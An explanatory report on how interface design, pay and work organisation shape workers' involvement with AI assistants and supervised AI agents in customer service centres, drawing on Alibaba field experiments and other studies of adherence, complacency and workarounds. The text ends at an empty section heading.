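# How interface and organisation shape human involvement in AI-assisted service work

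## What service centres do and where AI enters the work

A service centre handles customers' requests by phone, chat or online form. Banks, shops, airlines and public agencies run their own centres or pay contractors to do it. Many of the workers work from home. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of the official service workers at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, worked entirely remotely in November 2023. Companies often call these workers "agents", which has become awkward now that "AI agent" names a kind of software.

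AI enters the work in two main forms. An AI assistant transcribes, suggests or drafts while a worker talks to the customer. An AI agent talks to the customer itself and carries out steps of the service, such as a refund, usually with a worker in the background. How much the worker shapes the result and how many of the system's mistakes they catch depend on the interface, pay, the worker's idea of the job and how the centre divides the work. Jooss, Solnet and colleagues argue in *Artificial intelligence and work design* that the design of such jobs always results from managers' choices, even where the technology makes some designs more tempting. The paper is conceptual, but Alibaba's record fits its argument, since the company tested both forms on Taobao within eight months of 2024.

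### One request, one worker

Suppose a customer orders a lamp from a page that promised free delivery, then finds an $8 delivery charge on the bill and opens a chat. Taobao is a good model for what follows because Ni and colleagues classed 56.5% of its service chats as after-sales issues, a group that includes questions about shipping fees.

Service begins with triage, in which a chatbot classifies the customer's problem, retrieves the order and offers answers from a predefined set. If none of them settles the matter, a matching algorithm routes the customer to a worker, based partly on workers' past performance. The worker takes no part in either step. The company sets the rules and is responsible for them.

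The worker then greets the customer and restates the problem until the customer confirms it. A sidebar in the chat window holds the order history, notes of earlier contacts and a library of standard replies and procedures, which the worker can search by keyword. There the worker finds that a discount code took the order just below the threshold for free delivery. The worker may need approval from the seller or a back-end system to refund the $8. Ni and colleagues say the need for approval is why a chat can take so much longer than the diagnosis. On average it took about 36 seconds to establish the customer's problem and nearly eight minutes to finish the chat. Finally, the worker records the outcome and closes the case, and the customer can rate the service from one to five.

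### The same request with an AI assistant

In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new workers, chosen at random. The assistant ran on Qwen, Alibaba's own family of large language models. It suggested a diagnosis of the problem and a solution in a separate box that only the worker could see. For the lamp, the diagnosis might be "delivery charge applied because the order total fell below the threshold" and the solution "offer to ask the seller for a refund".

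The worker could send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it and type. The assistant worked only in the opening stage, so triage, routing, the approval, the record and the goodbye did not change. The assistant's text reached the customer only if the worker sent it, and it then counted as the worker's own message. If the assistant overlooked the discount code and the worker sent its suggestion with one click anyway, the customer would get a wrong explanation and the bad rating would go to the worker.

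### The same request with an AI agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on the other form, with 647 workers on the same platform. Workers handled chats about non-standard problems as before. Chats about standardised problems were classed as "AI-eligible", and an AI agent took them on for workers in the treatment group.

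If the lamp dispute qualifies, the AI agent talks to the customer, checks the order and follows the same standard procedure as a worker would. One worker supervises the chat through a dedicated interface while personally handling other chats. Because nobody can read several conversations closely at once, a monitoring algorithm also tracks the chat and flags signs of failure. Either the algorithm or the worker can trigger an escalation, which hands the chat to the worker to finish. If neither does, the AI agent completes the case alone, as happened in 35% of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent began.

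| Step | Worker alone | Worker with AI assistant | AI agent supervised by a worker | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and routing | Software acts; the company can change the rules | The same | The same, and software also picks the chats for the AI agent | The company |
| Conversation | The worker acts and can change course | The worker acts, with a drafted opening to send, edit or ignore | The AI agent acts; the worker can take over | The worker |
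| Lookup | The worker acts | Software drafts a diagnosis; the worker can check it against the order | The AI agent acts; the worker can check it if watching | The worker |
| Resolution | The worker proposes; seller or back-end system can refuse | The same, with a drafted proposal | The AI agent proposes or carries it out; the worker can step in before it is final | The worker to the company, the company to the customer |
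| Record | The worker acts | The worker acts | The AI agent acts, or the worker after a takeover | The worker |
| Rating | The customer acts | The customer acts | The customer acts | The worker, though less clearly with an AI agent |

Across the table, the software takes over more of the action from the worker, but the last column hardly changes. Wang and colleagues write that the designated worker "retained responsibility for service completion", regardless of who handled the conversation. The bottom row is hedged because of how Alibaba paid workers. It multiplied their piece-rate pay by a quality bonus for ordinary chats but paid by volume for AI-eligible ones. A worker could therefore be formally responsible for an AI-eligible chat but lose little pay when it went badly.

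Commercial products come in more varieties than these. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) sorts features of the Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow service platforms into six modes. Two are versions of the AI assistant. In one, the software only supplies information, and in the other it drafts a full reply that a worker must approve. These two can be hard to separate, as Wulf and colleagues place Microsoft's Copilot in the first group but also describe a button in it that drafts a reply. Two further modes are versions of the supervised AI agent. ServiceNow's software hands a conversation over when its confidence in what the customer wants drops below a threshold, typically around 60%, whereas Salesforce gives supervisors live transcripts and lets them decide when to intervene. Alibaba's system combined automatic handover with intervention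 by supervisors.

The remaining two modes are full automation and a workflow that always stops at a fixed point for a person, for example to sign off on every refund above a certain sum. Wulf and colleagues worked from the vendors' public documents, so the six modes describe how the products are supposed to work, not how workers use them.

### What the centre measures

Managers of service centres mostly see this work through four numbers: handling time, the number of simultaneous chats, the customer rating and repeat contact.

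Handling time is the time a request takes. In chat research it usually means chat duration, the time from the first message to the last. Chat duration averaged 462 seconds in Wang and colleagues' data, and it reflects the customer's time more than the worker's.

The number of simultaneous chats is how many conversations a worker has open at once. In the same data, it averaged 3.14 at the start of a new chat. Because workers divide their time among these chats, a chat's duration overstates the effort they put into it. Of those 462 seconds, workers spent about 248 active in the chat and most of the rest away from it.

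The customer rating, given at the end of a chat, averaged 3.57 out of five. Only 17% of chats received one, and the customers who left ratings may not be representative of the rest.

Repeat contact is a customer's return with the same issue within a set number of days, which centres take as a sign that the first conversation did not resolve it. The rate depends partly on the length of this window. Wang and colleagues count returns within seven days and find repeat contact after 43% of chats, while Ni and colleagues use three days and find 38%. The measure also cannot distinguish a customer who gives up on the $8 from one who got it back, since neither returns.

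The lamp example shows how these numbers can mislead. Suppose the worker quotes the delivery rule and closes the chat in four minutes. The customer rereads the product page, which listed free delivery with no conditions, and returns the next day. A second worker spends nine minutes getting the seller's approval. If the first worker had done that, the centre would have logged one nine-minute chat. Instead it logs two chats averaging six and a half minutes, which is twice as many completed chats and an average duration more than a quarter shorter. Yet the centre has spent thirteen minutes on a nine-minute problem, and the customer has waited a day. The repeat contact is the only sign of this in the centre's figures, unless the customer left a rating.

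Speed and quality also diverged in the Alibaba data, though in a different way. Wang and colleagues compared chats that the AI agent finished alone with similar chats that workers handled from start to finish. The AI agent's chats were about 48% shorter, and customers rated them 0.858 points lower on the five-point scale. Customers made repeat contact at practically the same rate after both kinds of chat. Wang and colleagues infer that the AI agent solved customers' problems but that customers disliked how it communicated. That seems plausible, but few of these chats had ratings, and the chats that the AI agent finished without escalation may have differed from the workers' chats in ways that matching on recorded characteristics did not capture.

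### Interface, involvement and oversight

In this work, the interface includes the actions the screen offers, what happens if the worker does nothing, when the screen prompts the worker, and how much effort each action takes, as well as how the screen looks.

Alibaba's two systems differ on all four counts. Workers using the assistant could send, edit or ignore its suggestions, while the AI agent's supervisor could watch or take over. If the worker did nothing, the assistant's suggestion went unsent, but the AI agent continued the conversation to its end. The assistant showed its suggestions at the start of a chat, whereas the monitoring algorithm alerted the supervisor only when it detected a risk of failure, possibly many messages in. Sending the assistant's drafted reply took one click, and correcting it meant copying, rereading and retyping. Taking over from an AI agent takes even more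 effort, because the worker has to turn away from another customer and catch up on a conversation they weren't part of.

Human involvement is anything a worker does that affects what an AI-supported service delivers, whether or not anyone means it as a check. Human oversight is involvement that serves to detect and correct the system's errors, by someone with the knowledge, time and authority to do so. A worker who sends the drafted explanation of the delivery charge without opening the order is not overseeing the system, but is still involved, even indispensable, because the customer would otherwise receive nothing.

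The conditions in the definition can fail one at a time. A supervisor may read every line of the AI agent's chat and not know that the product page promised free delivery. Another may know it and be busy with three other customers. A third may see the mistake in time but lack the permission to reverse a refusal. On an organisation chart all three would count as human oversight. (Whether the process needs the worker in order to produce anything, or the worker can merely stop or change what it would produce anyway, is a further distinction that cuts across this one.)

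### How common the two arrangements are

Official statistics give low figures, mainly because they count all businesses, including the many that have no service centre. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey to which about 117,000 businesses responded, around 10% of those asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some business function. Customer service was one of the 15 functions on the questionnaire (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), but it was not among the three most common. The third was information technology, in which 41% of AI-using firms used AI, so at most about 7% of all American firms used any kind of AI in customer service.

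Canadian figures are similar. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the previous twelve months. Of those, 28.2% used virtual agents or chatbots, up from 24.8% a year earlier, so about 5% of all businesses used them. A 2026 survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, reported by the Western Standard, implies a figure between 2% and 3% for customer service applications such as chatbots.

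Firms that run large service centres surely use AI more than this. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by their number of employees, the American figure for AI use in any function rises from 18% to 32%. Federal Reserve (2026) researchers compared the Census figure of 18% with an employment-weighted 78% from another business survey taken at nearly the same time. Weighting raises the Census figure only to 32%, so much of the remaining gap must come from differences in the surveys' samples and questions. AI use also varies by industry. Statistics Canada found that 40.4% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 7.9% of wholesalers.

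Vendors report much higher AI use. Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey conducted in 13 countries in March and April 2026, found that 85% of service organisations used some form of AI and that the share using AI agents had risen from 39% to 66% in a year. A higher figure is expected because the respondents all work in customer service, but Salesforce also sells AI agents, and an organisation that has adopted one may use it for only a small share of its requests. Practitioners are less optimistic about AI than this growth suggests. Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI*, a consultancy survey, found that the share of respondents who believed technology could take over most requests fell from 40% to 22% in 2026. Adoption also does not determine what happens to staff, as the research firm Gartner (2026) found that 85% of service leaders were adding tasks to workers' roles.

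The official figures do not separate AI assistants from AI agents. The closest is the Census finding that 66% of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks. This suggests that assistants may be more common than agents, but the finding covers every business function, from marketing to research.

The number of firms using AI is also a poor guide to how many conversations it handles. At Taobao in August 2024, only 5.8% of chats in the experiment were eligible for the AI agent. That figure is two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since. Septianto (2026), in *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service*, cites more recent company figures from Australia: Commonwealth Bank's AI platform handles over two million conversations a month, and self-service AI "supported" 55% of customer enquiries at Australia Post in 2025. "Supported" could include a customer who asked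 a chatbot where a parcel was, got no useful answer, and then phoned a worker.

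## Using, editing and ignoring AI suggestions

A worker with an AI assistant decides whether a suggestion reaches the customer, in what wording and when. Workers can use this discretion to catch mistakes or just to save typing, and the usage figures often look the same either way.

In the lamp dispute, the worker could send the assistant's draft unchanged, edit it or leave it unsent. A worker who leaves it unsent may have ignored it, or may have read it and typed a reply that it influenced. Copying and editing leave a trace in the software, but reading usually doesn't.

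### What counts as following a suggestion

Adherence is the degree to which a worker's messages follow the AI's suggestions, and researchers measure it in different ways. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied technical support at a large American software company and measured the share of suggestions each worker followed, either by copying them or by typing something very similar. Ni and colleagues counted the chats at Alibaba in which the worker sent a suggestion, either unchanged or edited.

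| What the worker does | Software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft unchanged | Followed | Used ("complete adherence") |
| Edits the draft and sends it | Followed if the result is still very similar | Used ("partial adherence") |
| Reads the draft, then types a reply | Followed if the reply is very similar | Not used |
| Types without looking at the draft | Followed only if the reply happens to be very similar | Not used |

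Therefore, if a worker reads the draft, checks the order and types nearly the same sentence by hand, this counts as following the advice under the software company's measure but as rejecting it under Alibaba's.

At the software company, workers followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of workers ranged from 23% to 50%. At Alibaba, workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. They sent it unchanged in 17.1% of all chats and edited it in 4.4%. The 38% and 21.5% figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of suggestions and the second is a share of chats. Use varied widely at Alibaba, where 17.9% of the workers with access never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat.

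Neither measure records whether workers check the AI's suggestions. A worker who opens the order, confirms the diagnosis and sends the draft unchanged gets the same score as one who sends it unread. High adherence therefore does not prove carelessness, and a worker with low adherence may never have looked at the suggestions.

### Newer workers gain the most

The workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study answered small American businesses by chat, mostly from offices in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and workers spent much of that time diagnosing the problem. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a recent version of OpenAI's GPT in 2020. Its vendor had trained it further on the company's own conversations, marking those of top performers so that the model would learn their habits. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, but showed nothing when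 it had too little training data on a problem.

The company gave workers access in stages, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each worker's change after getting access with the change over the same months among workers without it. Across 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 got access, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 15%, from a base of roughly two. An earlier pilot did randomise access among about 50 workers, and the 22 who got it show gains of similar size. (The researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared these 22 with all their untreated colleagues.)

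Most of the 15% gain came from speed. Chats became 8.5% shorter and workers handled more of them at once, while the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed. The gains went mainly to less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

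Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School found a similar pattern in a year-long field experiment with 138 workers, published in *Management Science* in 2026. According to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary by the school's own AI Institute, workers with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and the estimates imply a 70% reduction in response time for a hypothetical worker on their first day. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* dates the data to between December 2020 and November 2021, and the vendor did not update its model in that time. With AI suggestions, customers' sentiment clearly improved for workers below the median of 190 days in the job, but the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant for the longer-serving half.

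Such gains could mean that newer workers learned from the assistant, or only that they passed its text on. The difference matters for oversight because a worker who only relays text is poorly placed to correct it. To investigate, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how fast workers were during system outages, when the assistant showed no suggestions. Workers who had had access for one month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got the assistant, but after three months of access they were faster. Only workers who had followed suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement.

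That looks like learning, and the text of the chats is consistent with that, since less skilled workers changed their writing more and came to write more like the most skilled. But outages are rare and do not happen at random, and the estimates are noisy. The only outcome measured is how long chats took, which does not show whether workers who became quicker without the assistant can also spot its mistakes.

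When workers lose the assistant, their speed may also hold up better than their morale. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI at a meal delivery company improved the mood of workers who handled only chats but worsened the mood of those who also covered other channels. They attribute the worsening to a shifted reference point, presumably because the other work now compared badly with assisted chat.

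How much the assistant helps depends on the problem as well as the worker. At the software company, it shortened chats by roughly 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare topics and 11% for the rarest. Workers already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. With a topic's overall frequency held constant, the assistant helped workers most with the problems they had personally met least often.

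### The effect of access and the effect of use

Alibaba chose at random which workers got its assistant, so managers' choices cannot explain the results. Access to the assistant improved service slightly on average. Workers identified the customer's problem 3.2 seconds sooner and finished the chat 5.7 seconds sooner. The average rating rose by 0.042 points, from 3.46 out of five, and repeat contact did not change.

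Those figures measure the effect of having access to the assistant, but workers with access did not use it in most chats. The effect of using a suggestion should therefore be larger. For example, if workers with access use a suggestion in 25 of 100 chats, and ratings across all 100 average 0.04 points higher than in the control group, the total gain is 4 points. If the 75 chats without a suggestion gained nothing, the other 25 gained an average of 0.16 points each. The calculation divides the effect of access by the difference in usage rates between the two groups.

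Ni and colleagues do the same with regression estimates. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points and usage by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of use is 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points. This figure applies to workers who used the assistant because they were given it. It doesn't predict the effect of Alibaba forcing suggestions on workers who never used them.

The division needs four assumptions. Chance must decide who gets access, as it did here. Access must raise use, which is certain when the control group has no assistant, and it must not make anyone use the assistant less, which is impossible for the same reason. Finally, access must affect ratings only through use. This last assumption is the doubtful one, because a worker who reads a draft, takes the diagnosis from it and types a reply counts as a non-user even though the assistant has changed the service. (A draft in one chat may also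 free time for another chat. That is less of a problem, since the calculation uses each worker's daily averages.)

Ni and colleagues tested this assumption on the workers who had access but never used it, and found no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The result is reassuring for speed, because the time these workers took to establish the problem changed by about 1%, against a fall of 8.2% for everyone with access. It is much less reassuring for ratings. Never-users' ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost the same as the 0.042 for the whole group, and the margin of error includes both zero and effects larger than the whole group's. The comparison is also no longer random, because never-users selected themselves. If they did benefit from drafts they read but didn't send, 0.184 is too high.

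To explain why customers rated the service higher but came back as often, Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's procedures still determined which refunds and exchanges workers could offer. But workers who used the assistant replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, including in the closing stage, when the assistant was no longer active. Customers uploaded fewer pictures and wrote shorter messages. In the Harvard experiment, suggestions likewise helped workers respond quickly to repeat complaints, such as those about recurring delivery problems, but customers' sentiment barely improved because a better message could not fix the deliveries.

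The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that customers who had just failed to get help from a chatbot grew suspicious when a human worker answered very quickly, and took the worker for another bot. Their sentiment improved when the worker took longer to reply. Deciding when to send a suggestion is therefore part of the worker's discretion, although neither measure of adherence covers it.

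### Why the best workers' service got worse

Both large studies found that the best workers' service got worse. At the software company, the most skilled fifth had small but statistically significant falls in resolution rate and customer satisfaction. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the results for ratings. Its two middle columns give the raw averages for workers who got the assistant.

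| Earlier ratings | Chats in which workers used a suggestion | Average rating before | Average rating during | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.812 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.185 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.076 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | 3.637 | 3.666 | −0.024 (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.283 |

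Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. A worker's ratings over four weeks depend partly on which customers happened to respond, so the lowest fifth contains unlucky workers and the highest fifth lucky ones. Both groups would drift back towards the average even without AI. Comparing each fifth with its own control group would remove this drift. The regressions adjust for each worker and each day, but the tables list no separate adjustment for how each fifth changed over time. The estimated effects are also close to the raw changes, at +0.812 against +0.797 in the lowest fifth. If workers in that fifth used the AI in every chat, the estimate would imply a gain of 2.1 points on a five-point scale, which is hard to believe for a drafted opening.

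Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem and found no strong sign of it. But they measured issues resolved per hour, while the best workers did worse on resolution rate and customer satisfaction.

The decline among Alibaba's top-ranked workers is probably not all drift back toward the average, because their repeat-contact rate also rose, by 0.9 percentage points, and the ranking was not based on repeat contact. There are three main explanations for why an assistant might make good workers worse.

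Overreliance means following advice more often than is good for the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top workers may accept an adequate suggestion because writing a better reply takes effort. This is consistent with their adherence data, in which highly skilled workers followed suggestions about as often as everyone else and increased their adherence at the same pace, though they gained little from it. The researchers also mention that suggestions may distract top workers, and adherence data cannot separate distraction from overreliance. They worry that if top workers copy the model's output, it will have less to learn from in the long run, because the vendor trains it on those workers' conversations. They saw no decline in the model during the study.

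Overreliance does not explain Alibaba's data well. The best workers there used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest-rated workers. They were also more sceptical of the assistant in a later company survey, where about half of the 35 who wrote comments raised concerns about accuracy.

Ni and colleagues' data offer little evidence that good workers lose time by reading and verifying drafts they don't need. The highest-rated workers took 6.4 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for the lowest-rated. The highest-rated also didn't reply significantly more slowly in the opening stage, where the drafts appeared.

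Top workers' slowdown came later, which is why Ni and colleagues favour the third explanation, disrupted attention across simultaneous chats. When these workers used the assistant, they spent about 24% more time away in other chats and replied about 16% more slowly while resolving the problem and 17% more slowly while closing the chat. Repeat contact within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later returns hardly changed. A customer who returns within ten minutes quite possibly had an unfinished conversation. The researchers also found no sign that top workers got a different mix of problems or worse diagnoses from the assistant.

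These estimates compare no use with use in every chat, so at the top workers' actual usage the changes would be about a fifth as large. Two of them, the extra time away and the slower replies during resolution, are statistically significant only by a lenient test. The explanation also leaves unclear why a drafted opening would draw a good worker away in the later stages. Drafts may make it so easy to open a new chat that the worker starts one before finishing the last. Half of top workers' departures led to the opening stage of another chat, but so did 60% of the lowest-rated workers' departures, so this habit does not set the top group apart. Disrupted attention is still the best of the three explanations for Alibaba, while the evidence for the software company weakly favours overreliance.

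### Reading while the customer talks

During a phone call, reading suggestions competes with listening to the caller. The University of St. Gallen's *Helping Agents Handle Challenging Calls* (2026) studied an assistant that listens to live calls and displays relevant facts without being asked. The assistant, Agent Assist, is a product of Spitch, which also hosts the report on its website. The authors call the study independent and say that its design, analysis and interpretation were their own responsibility.

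Twelve workers at a bank and a health insurer each took two calls from actors, one friendly and one angry, in the software they normally use. On the friendly call, they could skim the suggestions and answer without putting the customer on hold. On the angry call, some could not read and listen at the same time, and one worker wanted no more than "one and a half bullet points" on the screen. Workers also commonly complained about repetition. When the same suggestion kept reappearing, they stopped reading the feed, but checking for new suggestions still took attention. They asked for a way to dismiss suggestions they had already seen.

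The University of St. Gallen researchers also ran two controlled studies with a scripted service case. In an online study of 103 people, the assistant improved performance with rude customers but had no clear effect with polite ones. In a laboratory study, 91 people handled only angry calls. Those who received suggestions performed better, finished sooner and had less dilated pupils, a sign of lower mental effort. The researchers conclude that the assistant takes over the search for facts, which leaves workers more capacity to stay composed.

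The interviews only partly support the finding from controlled studies that the assistant helps on angry calls. Some workers said it helped them recover when they lost track of a hard call, but others found its text hardest to use when the caller was angry. Experience might explain the difference, though with only twelve interviews this is a guess. Study participants who are new to a case need the facts, while workers who already know the answer gain little from seeing it on the screen and still have to read it.

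### Do workers check what they send?

Complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right. Rising adherence would look the same whether workers had become complacent or had correctly learned to trust the system. At Alibaba, workers sent more and more suggestions unchanged over the four weeks, while the share they edited stayed flat. At the software company, adherence also rose, especially among experienced workers, who started at 30% and caught up with newer colleagues within five months.

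A better test is whether workers reject wrong suggestions. Ni and colleagues compared the problem named in each suggestion with the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated workers used 40.4% of suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't. The highest-rated workers used 19.7% and 15.5%, respectively. Ni and colleagues interpret this as evidence that workers were selective, but the gaps are only three or four percentage points. If every mismatch were an error, workers would have used wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones.

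Many mismatches were probably harmless. The researchers matched categories by keyword, and they usually counted a generic line such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch if the customer had been in touch before. Some workers will have edited the draft before sending it, or discovered the real problem only later in the chat. The data therefore don't show how many wrong diagnoses reached customers, but they do show that workers filtered very little, and that the best workers hardly filtered more than the weakest.

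Better AI models may make workers less careful about checking suggestions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment with recruiters cited by Ni and colleagues, found that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improved. Today's assistants make fewer mistakes than those of 2020 or 2024, but if service workers behave like the recruiters, they are less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

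Workload should also affect how much workers rely on suggestions, but the evidence conflicts. Alibaba surveyed workers five months after the experiment and received 834 responses. Two thirds said they tended to follow suggestions at busy times, and about half said they did so in complex cases, compared with 28% in simple ones. Checking suggestions is hardest when workers are busy or cases are complex. But in the experiment's logs, a given worker used the assistant slightly less when more chats were open. Workers may have misremembered what they did, or they may have taken "busy" to mean something other than having many chats open.

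Experience probably matters most. A senior worker told the University of St. Gallen researchers that someone new to the job says whatever comes up on the screen, so the information would have to be completely correct. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. But her warning fits the results from the software company, where the assistant helped workers most with problems they had rarely met. Workers have little to check the assistant's answer against when a problem is unfamiliar.

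## Working around the limits of the system

Designers of AI assistants expect workers to send, edit or ignore suggestions, but may not have planned for a transcript that stops halfway through a call or a form that keeps offering the wrong address. Workers then have to find their own way to finish the job, and these workarounds often don't appear in usage figures.

### What counts as a workaround

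Research on workarounds often starts from *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), which draws on some 300 articles, many of them about hospitals and business software. It defines a workaround as "a goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, which people make because they perceive an obstacle to a goal. The obstacle can be a technical fault, an unusual case, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal can be the organisation's or the worker's own.

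A workaround requires four things: an established way of doing the work, a goal, an obstacle that someone might want to get past, and the ability to think of an alternative and carry it out. A worker who sees that the system's answer is wrong but knows no other way to find the right one cannot work around the problem.

Workarounds are deliberate, so mistakes do not count. Fraud is harder to classify. Alter allows that a workaround may be fraudulent, but also says that a technician who records his own mistake as "customer error" is simply lying. The concept is broad, and Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) found in *Conceptualizing Workarounds* that researchers use the word for different things.

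For service centres, it works better to define a workaround more narrowly, as a deliberate departure from a system's intended use in order to get the work done despite an obstacle. This excludes cheating, which benefits the worker without helping to get the work done. The table applies the definition to seven cases.

| What the worker does | Deliberate? | Departs from intended use? | Gets the work done? | Result |
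|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords a draft in the edit box | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary correction |
| Refuses to fill in a compulsory form | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Mistypes a meter number | No | Yes | No | Error |
| Records their own mistake as the customer's | Yes | Yes | No | Cheating |
| Enters invented details so that the system will show a price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Workaround |
| Keeps private notes during a call | Yes | Depends | Yes | Borderline |
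| Deletes a drafted summary and types a new one | Yes | Depends | Yes | Borderline |

Private notes are a workaround when they replace something the system should do, for instance when a worker stores addresses in them because the system keeps losing them. Notes that only hold an address for a minute, until the worker types it into the form, are not a workaround. If the notes stay on the worker's computer after the call, they are also what Alter calls a shadow system, an unofficial set of records. The centre may not know that these records exist, and so may be unable to correct or delete the customer data in them.

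A worker who replaces a draft summary with their own is making a thorough correction if the form allows overwriting, but is working around the system if the centre requires them to start from the draft. The keystrokes are the same in both cases, so a researcher with a keystroke log would also need the centre's rules to tell which it was.

### Thirteen workers at a power company

In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of such problems in a service centre. They spent a week at one regional call centre of a Chinese power company and interviewed 13 hotline workers at their desks. Six had been in the job for four months or less, and the longest-serving had ten years' experience. Qin works with the company's customer service department, so researchers from outside it collected and analysed the data.

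The workers answered calls, looked up standard replies and completed a form with the customer's name, meter number, phone number, address and reason for calling. The company had recently added an AI assistant that transcribed calls live, labelled callers' emotions, drafted the record and filled in parts of the form. Qin and colleagues don't name the large language model that wrote the drafts.

Workers liked the live transcript, which ran about a second behind the caller. One worker could not always remember a full address right away, so they scrolled up in the transcript to find it and pick the right meter. They said they "really can't do without" the transcript. Workers' complaints were about what happened when the assistant fell short.

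Phone numbers came out in fragments, so a worker had to enter them by hand. The assistant was supposed to save this typing, and one wrong digit can make the customer unreachable.

The transcription also often failed when callers had strong accents or spoke Cantonese. Sometimes it confused words that sound alike or missed part of the audio at the start of a call. Workers then had to follow the caller by ear, as they did before they had the assistant, while working out which parts of the text they could trust.

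In calls longer than half an hour, the transcript might stop after the first 10 or 15 minutes. One worker said this happened when customers had many follow-up questions or were upset, so workers lacked a full transcript in the calls where they would most want one. Another worker sometimes kept customer details in a separate document, mainly to supplement the transcript. When a customer asked about more than 20 electricity meters, the system showed only the current query, and the worker had to scroll back to review the earlier ones.

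The emotion detector reacted to loudness and often labelled a normal speaking volume as a bad attitude. Most workers ignored its labels because they could hear for themselves how the customer felt. Ignoring a label takes almost no effort, but it makes the feature useless, since workers also miss any correct warnings. This is non-use rather than a workaround, because the workers needed no substitute for the labels.

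The form gave workers less choice. When a worker clicked on the address field, a window opened with a suggested address. The worker had to go through several steps to select an address and then type the details. The system used the address to work out which power supply unit was responsible, and this affected who would get the job later. A team leader with ten years' experience said that accepting the defaults without checking would cause "many errors". But workers could make corrections only through the same window, which opened again each time, so correcting an address took longer. An interface like this makes it quicker to leave an almost-right address alone than to fix it, which gives a worker with a queue of callers a reason to leave it.

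Workers could use the drafted records only as rough templates. The same team leader preferred to describe a simple problem in a sentence or two, and said that cutting the draft down could take longer than typing from scratch. Workers also had to translate the language model's long descriptions in everyday language into the standard terms the company expected for each kind of request.

By the narrower definition, most of this is ordinary correction. Workers retyped, trimmed and checked inside the system, largely as the company must have expected. The clearest workaround at the centre used the AI to make up for a fault elsewhere. A worker's headset failed during a call, leaving the worker able to speak to the customer but not hear the answers, so the worker read the live transcript and replied as usual.

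Working from the transcript alone kept the service going after the headset failed, but it removed a check. Normally a worker hears the customer and can tell when the transcript is wrong. Here the transcript was the only source, and it broke up phone numbers and confused similar words. The worker could still have read details back to the customer and watched for a "no" on the screen. If the customer had spoken Cantonese, the worker might have had no usable information.

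Qin and colleagues sort the extra effort into three burdens, a scheme that comes from research on how public agencies treat citizens:

- The *learning burden* is the effort of understanding and adapting to the assistant, including its trouble with numbers, addresses and dialects.
- The *compliance burden* is the effort of making its output fit the organisation's procedures and vocabulary, which includes checking it by hand.
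- The *psychological burden* is the frustration of redundant or wrong text, especially under pressure.

The first label is a little misleading, because much of this burden is correcting the same kinds of error again and again. A worker who knows that the assistant breaks up phone numbers still has to type the next one. Practice will not reduce this work, though a better transcription model might. As for the psychological burden, the assistant also relieved workers of having to remember details, and most of them viewed it favourably. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the strain rose or fell overall.

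The study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It covers one centre and quotes only five of the 13 workers, and nearly all its evidence on forms comes from the team leader. The researchers had no log data, so they could not count how often workers overrode the emotion labels or measure whether the transcript saved more time than the corrections took. Workers may also have behaved or spoken differently because researchers were present.

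### The work of making tools fit together

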